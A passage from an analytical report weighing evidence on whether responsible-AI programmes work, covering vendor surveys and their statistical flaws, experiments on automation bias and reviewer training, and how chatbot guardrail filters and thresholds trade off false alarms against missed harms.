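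The 12% is less bad than it sounds, because it is compatible with executives who know a fair amount and make a mistake or two. Someone who got each match right 65% of the time would get all five right only about 12% of the time, if the answers were independent.

Survey results also depend on the questions. Four months earlier, EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reported that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. Companies can hardly have gone from that to seven measures out of ten in one summer. More likely, the later survey included measures that are easier to claim, such as having stated principles.

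### How monitoring could look effective without doing anything

Companies that monitor their AI differ from other companies in ways that could affect revenue, such as how much AI they use. The accounting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 business leaders for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). It found that 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. Companies with only a pilot also have little AI to monitor.

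In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, half are heavy users of AI and half are light users. Monitoring has no effect on revenue in this example. Heavy users have a 65% chance of reporting growth and light users have a 40% chance, whether or not they use monitoring.

| | With monitoring | Of these, report growth | Without monitoring | Of these, report growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users | 400 | 260 (65%) | 100 | 65 (65%) |
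| Light AI users | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| All companies | 500 | 300 (60%) | 500 | 225 (45%) |

In the bottom row, companies with monitoring are 33% more likely to report growth, which is almost EY's figure. This is an example of confounding, because a third factor, the amount of AI in use, produces the correlation between the programme and the result. An analyst can remove this confounder by comparing heavy users only with other heavy users, but would then have to do the same for company size, industry, quality of management and anything else that matters, including things nobody measured.

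Errors in self-reporting can widen the gap. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 executives surveyed run growing companies without monitoring but wrongly believe they have it. The survey would then show growth at 350 of the 550 companies reporting monitoring and 175 of the 450 reporting none, so companies with monitoring would appear 64% more likely to grow.

Causation could also run the other way, since a company already making money from AI can afford a monitoring system and has more reason to want one. EY allows for this by calling the link between responsible AI and performance "symbiotic", but a company deciding whether to pay for monitoring needs to know how strong the effect is in each direction.

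EY's figures on losses are more relevant to harm. Companies that lost more than $10 million had on average 4.5 of ten correct controls, and companies that lost $1 million or less had 6.4. Heavy use of AI doesn't easily explain this difference, since heavy users would probably have more controls and also more to lose. The controls may have reduced losses. Or well-run companies may install more controls but lose less because they hire better engineers and choose safer projects. Executives whose companies have just lost $10 million might also judge their controls more harshly.

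EY also found that companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles had experienced 30% fewer risks. A written statement alone seems unlikely to cause this difference, and the principles are probably a sign of other things those companies do.

### EY's surveys of AI agents in 2026

For *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Only 6%, or about 105, had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning that the organisation can monitor most or all of its agents, detect problems and recover from them.

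One result comes closer to measuring prevention than anything in the 2025 survey. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that, among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the chain of control had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. The gap is probably too large to be chance, even with so few organisations in the first group.

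The survey result is still hard to interpret, partly because it depends on how many errors the agents made. An organisation that caught its only error counts as a success, while one that caught 199 out of 200 counts as a failure. Errors that nobody noticed don't count. The chain of control includes detection and recovery by definition, so a leader who believes the organisation can detect and reverse errors will tend to answer yes to both questions.

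Organisations with the chain of control were also more willing to let agents act alone. Of these organisations, 54% would let agents carry out financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of those without it. For regulatory filings, the shares were 46% and 24%. An organisation that stops a larger share of its errors but lets agents do twice as much could let through as many errors as before. EconoTimes notes that the survey shows an association between the controls and the savings but doesn't show that the controls caused the savings.

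EY's smaller US survey, of 202 senior decision-makers at large public companies, shows how far practice can be from policy. EY (2026) reported in September that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, a summary by a governance adviser, reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports that 47% knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. Nearly every company therefore had evidence that a governance policy existed, but almost half had evidence that governance did not always operate in practice.

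The most encouraging result in that survey is that 92% of the organisations that put their AI through a formal assurance review found problems. Neely adds that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. This is better evidence than a correlation with revenue, because it describes an effect of the reviews themselves. Details of the problems would make it stronger, since a reviewer who has to find something can usually find a minor fault, such as a missing document.

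### BCG's survey and a panel of experts

The 2025 edition of BCG's survey with MIT Sloan Management Review had 1,221 respondents in 70 countries. BCG reports that 85% were implementing responsible AI, up from 52% in 2022, but only 25% had a fully mature programme, up from 16%. Among those with any programme, the mature share changed little, from 31% to 29%. Almost a third of the programmes were less than a year old, so many could not yet have shown an effect on rare incidents.

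BCG reports that leaders in responsible AI are twice as likely as other companies to gain business benefits from their efforts. But the two groups are judging different things. A company with a large programme has more activity to credit for a good result, and its managers have a budget to defend.

Correlations that favour responsible AI programmes should be treated as cautiously as those that count against them. In BCG's figures, the share of companies with a programme rose sharply between 2022 and 2025. Recorded incidents also rose, by 56% in 2024 according to PwC and by 51% in 2025 according to BCG. Hardly anyone would conclude that the programmes caused the incidents, because companies were using far more AI by the end of the period.

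The two organisations also asked a panel of 20 academics and practitioners whether mature responsible AI programmes minimise AI system failures. *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that 17 of them agreed or strongly agreed. The panel included people who run responsible AI at large companies such as Salesforce and H&M, who know the work well but were also judging the value of their own jobs.

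Some of the panel's reasoning makes the claim true by definition. Linda Leopold of H&M says that a mature programme must be comprehensive, covering fairness, security, robustness and other dimensions, and must work at both the strategic and the operational level. Such a programme should prevent many failures. Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University goes further and argues that an AI system that isn't ethically mature isn't successful. On these definitions, if a company's programme failed, one could say that it had not been mature. Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute answered "It depends", because there was no agreed standard for what responsible AI involves.

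The most useful objection came from Richard Benjamins of the telecoms company Telefónica, a panellist who agreed with the claim. He pointed out that detecting a failure doesn't prevent it unless the company acts, and that action is less certain "when the 'failure' is beneficial for the business model". For example, a chatbot that wrongly tells customers they cannot return a coat saves the retailer money, so a retailer with a mature programme might find the error quickly and still be slow to fix it.

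The panel's opinions are reasonable evidence about programme design. Its members have relevant experience, think such programmes could work, and can explain how. None of them gives failure counts from before and after a programme began.

### An academic survey with the same problem

University researchers have also struggled to get good data. *Responsible AI Management*, by Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz, reports on a 2023 Ohio State University survey of US companies, funded by the technology company Cisco. A professional association for privacy specialists emailed the survey to 35,000 people and other groups passed it on, but the researchers received only 75 usable responses.

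The researchers acknowledge that companies with little to report may have been less inclined to reply, so the results could make responsible AI look better than it is. They asked people to take part only if they could put a value on their company's programme, which probably also excluded some who doubted it had any.

Everyone who answered the question said their company's programme provided at least some value, and almost 40% said "a lot" or "a great deal". The published percentages match a total of just 48 answers. Some respondents reported value even though their company's programme was "nonexistent" or not yet implemented. They may have been thinking of scattered activities they wouldn't call a programme, or of the value they expected, but in either case they weren't reporting a measured result.

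More mature programmes tended to have higher estimates of value, with a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly). Hirsch and colleagues call these figures "subjective estimates" and say they didn't assess the programmes' actual value or compare it with the cost.

The researchers also looked for links between specific activities and kinds of value. For example, companies that had identified how their AI might harm customers rated the improvement in product quality higher than companies that had not. This is plausible, since a team that looks for harms should find some defects. But with 14 activities and six kinds of value there are 84 possible pairs, and about eight would pass the researchers' 90% confidence test by luck alone. The researchers also required a fairly large difference, which would remove some of these chance results. They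 call for research on actual outcomes and conclude that the small number of respondents "precludes any definitive conclusions about these relationships", a caveat missing from the sellers' press releases.

### How 2% and 99% can both be published

PwC puts the share of companies that have an AI incident in a year at 2%, while EY reports that 99% have lost money from AI risks. Figures from other surveys range widely between these two. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a March poll of technology executives, 45% reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data. The figures cover different events, companies and periods.

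| Rate | What counts | Whose companies | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Harm recorded in the AI Incident Database | About 1 million AI users, midsized and large | 2024 | Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues |
| 2% | The same, plus assumed unrecorded incidents | The same | One year | Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues |
| 36% | AI incident with material negative effects | Senior decision-makers, large US public companies | To date | Neely |
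| 45% | Confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data | US technology executives | 12 months | EY, March 2026 |
| 70% | At least one AI system failure | Respondents to a global survey | To date | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| 99% | Financial loss from AI-related risks | Executives, revenue above $1 billion | To date | EY, October 2025 |
| 99% | Agent problem or near miss that needed intervention | Business and government leaders | 12 months | EconoTimes |

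The definitions explain most of the spread. The most common risks in EY's 2025 survey were non-compliance with AI regulations, damage to sustainability goals and biased outputs. A company could report a loss because it paid lawyers to correct its paperwork, or because its AI made it miss an energy target, even if nobody outside the company suffered harm that the AI Incident Database would record. The 2026 agent survey includes near misses, which presumably cover cases such as an employee stopping an agent from emailing the wrong attachment. EY did not assess how severe the problems were.

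Company size also matters, because EY surveyed very large companies, which may run hundreds of AI systems. If a company had 230 systems and each had a 2% chance of a problem in a year, the chance of at least one problem would be 99%. PwC's 2% applies to whole companies rather than single systems, but the example shows how easily a small risk per system can become a near certainty for a whole company.

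The high rates of reported loss show that AI causes trouble, but they are of little use for testing whether a programme works. In EY's 2025 survey, only about ten companies reported no loss, too few to compare with the rest. A company that has adopted seven of the ten measures and one that has adopted two will probably both be among the 99% that reported a loss. To find out whether the measures help, researchers would need to compare the number and size of each company's losses, taking into account how much AI it uses.

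PwC's halving applies to its own simulated incidents, so it gives a buyer no reason to think that a programme would cut EY's 99% to 50%.

### The sellers' replies

PwC defends its simulation by saying the results "may be directional rather than exact". This defence works for the financial results. The simulated companies with programmes had slightly less to spend on technology and talent, so they could have fallen behind in the model, and it is mildly interesting that they didn't. The defence works less well for incidents, because PwC probably built the direction into the model. Unless it allowed for programmes that had no effect or a harmful one, "RAI effectiveness" could only reduce incidents.

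In its 2025 release, EY describes responsible AI only as "correlated" with good performance. But in its article on the same survey, EY advises companies to go further with responsible AI to raise the return on their AI investments, which makes sense only if the governance causes the return.

BCG could reply that surveys like these aren't a fair test because most programmes are too superficial. A weak result for the average programme, which neglects testing, wouldn't show that a thorough one fails. That is fair, but BCG would need to define a thorough programme before looking at the results. Otherwise a seller could dismiss any failure by saying the client's programme wasn't mature.

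The sellers' best reply is that companies are deploying AI now and can't wait for a trial with 4,600 participants. A board that has to decide this year may reasonably pay for controls that make sense in principle, as it does for many other precautions. But it should then judge each control on its design and price, and disregard the 50% figure.

Sellers could also produce better evidence without a large trial. PwC could publish the effectiveness values it used and show how the results change when effectiveness is zero. Any of these firms could ask a few dozen clients to log serious AI errors and the number of decisions or conversations their systems handled, using the same method for six months before a programme starts and six months after. Without a comparison group, the figures wouldn't prove that the programme caused an improvement, but they would at least describe actual errors.

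## Experiments on staff training and human review

Testing a whole programme would take thousands of companies, but researchers can test a single control with a few dozen professionals. They give the professionals advice from an AI system, plant errors in some of it, and count how many errors the professionals accept. Such experiments now cover two controls that most vendors recommend, staff training and human review.

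### Why reviewers miss a machine's mistakes

In theory, training teaches people how AI systems fail, so that they know when to distrust the output, and a human reviewer then catches the remaining mistakes. Suppose the insurer's language model drafts 1,000 letters, and 50 of them wrongly refuse a claim. Five customers receive a wrongful refusal if the claims handlers catch 90% of these letters, and 30 do if the handlers catch only 40%.

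The machine's answer influences the person checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in medical diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, explains it as a way of saving mental effort, since people who already have an automated answer look for less evidence of their own. In one study it cites, clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they went on to prescribe unnecessary drugs.

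Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

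Reviewers can also overlook what the AI leaves out. In a small British study that Sánchez cites, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. A claims handler could similarly fail to notice that an otherwise accurate letter omits the policy clause that covers the claim.

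Telling reviewers to be more suspicious doesn't necessarily help, because they may reject good advice as well as bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice, but also about 28% of the correct advice. Rejecting 30.5% of the advice at random would have caught the same share of the errors, so the participants' judgement added only about eight percentage points. Even if they found the right answer every time they overrode a mistake, they were right in at most 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

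The researchers also tried richer ways of presenting the advice. People followed 77.4% of the correct advice with one interface, up from 67.8% with another, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The richer presentation seems to have made people more trusting in general, without helping them tell good advice from bad. A useful course or review procedure has to improve that ability, and an experiment can detect an improvement only if it includes both correct and incorrect advice.

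### Whether training helps people catch errors

The most relevant trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

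Physicians offered error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered advice with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if their scores on the other cases were unaffected, they lost an average of about 28 points on the misleading ones. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

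The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but part of it could have arisen because the comparison group received correct advice, which presumably helped. A physician who rejected every planted error would not have had that help, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. An additional group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled.

The trial also can't estimate the effect of the training or show that it was ineffective, because every participant had taken the course and there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. Sánchez draws the same conclusion. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, or the same 14. But 20 hours of training, including practice in critical evaluation, did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice.

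To answer the question, a trial would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with either correct or flawed advice. Judging by the uncertainty in the Pakistani result, four groups of 22 physicians would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a course that shrank the gap by about 12 points, for example from 26 to 14. A consultancy that sells AI training could recruit 88 people from a single client.

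In another trial by the same research group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, both groups had taken AI training, so the difference in their scores measures the value of the AI rather than the training. Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those using conventional resources. LUMS, the Lahore university where the group works, says the 20 hours of training included how to recognise the AI's errors. GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it, so giving a trained human the final say lowered the average score on these cases.

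An earlier trial of 50 physicians, which Sánchez also reviews, found almost no benefit from GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without. That trial didn't test training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests, based on recent work, that AI support may help more when doctors also receive AI training. This is possible, but other differences between the two trials could explain their results. The Pakistani physicians used a newer model, and without AI they scored far lower than the physicians in the earlier trial, so they had more room to improve.

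Some training may even make matters worse. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 BCG consultants, 373 of whom had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. The researchers designed the case to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting.

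| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Persuasiveness and coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The overview consisted of videos and documents about using the tool effectively, and was not meant to teach people to check the answers. The gap between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level, so it could be due to chance. But it fits the results from a separate set of creative and analytical tasks that suited GPT-4, where consultants who received the overview produced slightly better work than those with GPT-4 alone. They had probably learned to use the model more effectively without learning to judge when it was wrong.

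The graders who scored the recommendations for persuasiveness didn't know the correct answer, much like a manager reading a recommendation for the first time. They gave wrong recommendations written with AI about 7 out of 10, and correct recommendations written without it about 6. A manager who judged by the quality of the argument would tend to approve the wrong recommendation.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one misleading task. They also used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and current models would probably solve the case, so a company shouldn't expect the same drop in accuracy today. It is still hard to know which tasks a model can't handle, though, and it may get harder as failures become rarer. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) concludes that companies should train people to exercise judgement rather than outsource it.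 The experiment supports this only indirectly, because no group received such training.

A different type of course produced a more encouraging result, though it was tested on resistance to persuasion by a chatbot. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, randomly assigned 274 Americans to watch a video on the history of AI or to complete an interactive tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training. Participants then met a chatbot that tried to influence them, for example by asking for money. The chatbot's odds of success were 42% lower among those who had taken the tutorial. The result was barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction. The chatbot's success rate was also lower in the tutorial group when it was collecting for a children's charity, so the tutorial may have made people harder to persuade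 in general. The study didn't measure whether they became better at finding mistakes.

None of these experiments randomly assigned some workers to a course on checking AI output and then compared how many errors trained and untrained workers caught. Microsoft's 99% completion rate shows that employees finished a course but doesn't measure whether they catch more errors. Test results may not show what staff learned either, because staff can cheat, as happened on an AI course at KPMG.

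### Who reviewers think is responsible

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the name a company gives its AI affects how carefully people check its work. In the experiment, reported in a preliminary draft by researchers at Boston University and BCG, managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The documents were the same for every manager, but the researchers randomly attributed them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

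The researchers scored the reviews with a measure called F1, which combines two shares. Recall is the share of planted errors that a manager caught, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that were real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Managers who believed the documents came from an AI tool averaged 0.48, where a perfect review scores 1. A manager who raised no false alarms would get that score by catching about 32% of the errors. These experienced managers therefore missed many errors, whichever label the documents carried.

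The "AI employee" label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes across all 813 managers in the analysis. The researchers then looked separately at managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their org charts, a group that made up 23% of the people in an earlier survey. In this subgroup, the label lowered F1 by about 0.07 from a baseline of 0.44, or 16%. These managers also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

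BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarises an article in Harvard Business Review, omits the subgroup. It refers to "more than 1,200 managers" and reports that they identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. The 1,200 matches the survey, which 1,261 managers answered. If 23% of the managers in the experiment belonged to the subgroup, it had about 187 members, and only about 125 of them saw one of the two AI labels. The 18% may come from a different measure, such as recall alone, or from a later analysis. In either case, a company that doesn't put AI on its organisation chart has no reason to expect such a drop, because the estimated effect for managers at those companies was close to zero and slightly positive.

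The subgroup result is still plausible. The researchers assigned the labels at random, and the pattern did not appear when they split the managers by industry, company size or personal use of AI instead. But a result from one subgroup is more likely to be due to chance than a result from a whole sample, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

The managers in the subgroup were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for an additional review when an unnecessary request would cost them money. Wiles and colleagues worry that reviewers were using the extra review to replace their own effort. Asking for another review could also be a sensible response to uncertainty, and it would help if the next reviewer were more careful. Like Deloitte, the researchers recommend making responsibilities clear. They suggest naming a person who answers for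 each AI agent's work, but they did not test whether this improves checking.

The order of the work may also matter. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a report from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, especially if the AI also gave an explanation. This is a problem for the most common form of human review, in which the reviewer reads the AI's draft first. The insurer's handlers could instead read the claim file and record a provisional decision before the software shows them the letter. That would take longer and reduce the savings from using AI, so the insurer might reserve it for large claims.

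### Warnings and traffic lights

A warning is one of the cheapest controls a company can add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments about an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, which they could do well without help. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were wrong whenever a sample had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

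In the first experiment, some of the 175 students heard that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others heard that 80% were correct, and the rest heard nothing about its accuracy. Those who heard the 20% figure made fewer errors on the misleading samples than those who heard nothing, but the difference was clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy.

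The students who received no information about the AI's accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, but they had still followed more of its bad advice. Knowing roughly how often the AI failed didn't help them recognize which answers to reject. This is a problem for courses that mostly teach staff that language models sometimes make things up.

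In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases reduced the influence of the bad advice. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. Warned participants did better than unwarned ones but still made more errors than this group. On this task, which people already do well, not using the AI prevented more errors than warning people about it.

A warning about a specific answer should be more useful, because the reviewer then knows where to look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), the group behind the Pakistani trials, tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light and numerical rating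 for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Red meant low confidence, according to DecenTrialz, a listing of clinical trials.

Physicians with the traffic light scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. This is the best evidence here for any particular reviewer aid, because the trial used trained professionals, realistic cases and a randomised comparison. However, the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Much of the benefit probably came from the three additional models, which makes the aid partly a technical control rather than a change in human behaviour. If all three made the same error as the main model, the light could be green, and physicians might then trust the wrong answer more than they would have without it.

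### Review in ordinary work

In most of these experiments, the AI made errors far more often than a company would tolerate. It was wrong in half of the cases for the misled Pakistani physicians and in 12 of 40 test cases for the radiologists. A reviewer who sees one error in 200 documents might check less carefully than someone who sees them often. But a reviewer at work has more at stake than a participant with an imaginary patient, so reviewers in practice could catch a larger or smaller share of errors than participants did in the laboratory.

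*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes from real consultations by doctors who had a chatbot's help and doctors who didn't. The two sets of notes were barely distinguishable in a statistical analysis. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. But the notes might also look alike because the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed, and the analysis didn't test what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

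The strongest results from practice come from breast screening. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support, so the lower workload didn't come from missing more tumours.

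Sánchez suggests that human and AI readers combine well here because the AI's output is quick to check. The AI points to a spot on the scan, and the radiologist looks at it. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. If this hypothesis is right, it would explain much of the difference between the screening trial and the experiments with written cases. The insurer could make its draft letters easier to check in the same way, by quoting the policy clause behind each refusal and linking to the relevant page of the claim file. A handler could then check a letter in a minute instead of redoing the assessment.

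Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists who began using AI routinely to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so changes in the patients could explain the drop. If the effect is real, a review procedure that works in its first month could be weaker a year later, even though its logs look the same.

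### Which designs have support

Nearly all of this is evidence at the level of design, because it comes from experiments rather than from companies using the controls.

| Design | Result | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General AI course | Trained physicians still did worse with flawed advice; no untrained group | Effect on error-catching unknown |
| Overview of prompting | Better work on suitable tasks, perhaps more errors on a misleading one | Design, unfavourable for checking |
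| General warning | Fewer bad recommendations accepted, but more errors than without AI | Design, on an artificial task |
| Traffic light for each answer | 7.6 points higher among trained physicians | Design, on written cases |
| Reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer | Less deference to the AI | Design |
| Named person responsible for the AI's work | Recommended by Wiles and colleagues, not tested | None yet |
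| AI-supported reading of scans | More cancers found, with no increase in those missed | Outcome, in one national screening programme |

A buyer comparing courses should ask whether staff practise on correct and incorrect outputs from their own work, and whether the seller measures how many of each staff identify. In the better-supported designs for human review, the reviewer gives an independent opinion first and has something specific to check. There is little evidence for relying only on a rule that a human must approve each output.

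A company can also measure its own reviewers. Each quarter, the insurer could slip 100 letters with known wrongful refusals into the handlers' queue and remove them before they reach a customer. If the handlers caught 40, their true catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. The insurer couldn't get that figure from an approval log. It should also count how many correct letters the handlers reject, since a handler who rejected every letter would catch every error. It could find out whether the training course made a difference by training a randomly chosen half of the handlers first and comparing the two groups. The method should be familiar, since many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks.

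## How guardrails work and what tests of them show

Guardrails are easier to test than human reviewers because they are software. A company can run 10,000 labelled messages through a filter overnight, change one setting and run the same messages again. Being tired or watched can change how carefully a person reviews messages, but it doesn't affect a filter.

### One message through a guarded chatbot

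Suppose a bank customer types her card number into the bank's chatbot, complains that the bank's app "is killing me", and asks what it costs to close her savings account early. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells the parts of a system that could check this message. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes what each part does. The order below is one plausible way to arrange them.

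An input filter looks for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model. It should recognise "killing me" as a figure of speech, though a crude filter might not. Next, a topic restriction would stop the message if the customer had asked which shares to buy, because the bank has described investment advice as a forbidden topic. A word filter also looks for exact matches with listed words, such as swear words or competitors' names.

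The system can then refuse the whole message or, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) explains, mask the card number by replacing it with a tag. The tag shows the model that the customer gave a card number without revealing the digits. A fixed pattern can find most card numbers, but names and addresses vary more, so the software has to estimate what counts as personal data and will miss some of it.

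The model now drafts an answer from the bank's documents, for example that closing early costs 90 days' interest. A grounding check looks for claims in the draft that the documents don't support and checks whether the draft addresses the question. An output filter then checks the reply for harmful content, forbidden topics and personal data. If the reply passes, the customer receives it.

If a check fails, the system can block the message and show a standard reply the bank wrote in advance. It can also rewrite the answer using what the check found, or pass the conversation to a member of staff. Blocking takes the least work, but a customer who asks an innocent question about fees and gets the standard reply is left without an answer.

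AI agents need more checkpoints because they also take actions. Microsoft offers four: the user's message, the request an agent sends to another piece of software, what that software sends back, and the final output. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model underneath it. If the bank puts strict filters on the model but gives the agent a looser guardrail without the two middle checkpoints, nothing scans what the agent exchanges with other software. An assessor who looked only at the model's settings would wrongly conclude that its strict filters covered the agent.

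### Scores, thresholds and rare events

Most of these filters are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to score each message. The bank sets a threshold, and the system acts on any message that scores above it. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and lets the customer decide how to act on it. The bank might block anything above 0.9, send scores between 0.6 and 0.9 to a person, and let the rest through.

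Microsoft's filters sort content into four severity levels, and the customer chooses the level at which flagging starts. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on its content filter suggests a lower threshold for children's games than for games for adults. An administrator could easily get this backwards, because Microsoft's overview of guardrails labels the "Low" setting "Least restrictive", although by its own description that setting flags the most content.

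Even a good filter can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful messages are rare. Suppose the bank receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter's recall is 90%, so it catches 900 of them and misses 100. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, is only 1%, but 1% of 999,000 is 9,990. So only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged messages are harmful. The general formula for this share, the filter's precision, is:

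precision = (recall × b) ÷ (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row of the table shows the bank's filter, and the other two rows use invented but realistic rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Flags that are right |
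|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 970 | 30 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |

If staff spend one minute on each flag, reviewing the flags takes about 850 hours at the low threshold, about 180 at the middle one and about 28 at the high one. Moving from the middle to the low threshold catches 70 more harmful messages and adds about 40,000 false alarms. The bank might accept those false alarms to find 70 more customers who are threatening to hurt themselves, especially if a false alarm only adds a helpline number to the reply, but it would be very unlikely to accept them to catch 70 more insults.

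Differences in the base rate also make it hard to apply test results to real use. If half of the bank's messages were harmful, about 99% of the same filter's flags would be right instead of 8%, and its F1 score would be 0.94 instead of 0.15. At least half of the content in both of the main benchmarks below is harmful, so recall and the false-positive rate are more useful to a buyer than F1.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that a filter classifies correctly, is even less useful. On the bank's traffic, the filter is 99.0% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

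### Independent tests

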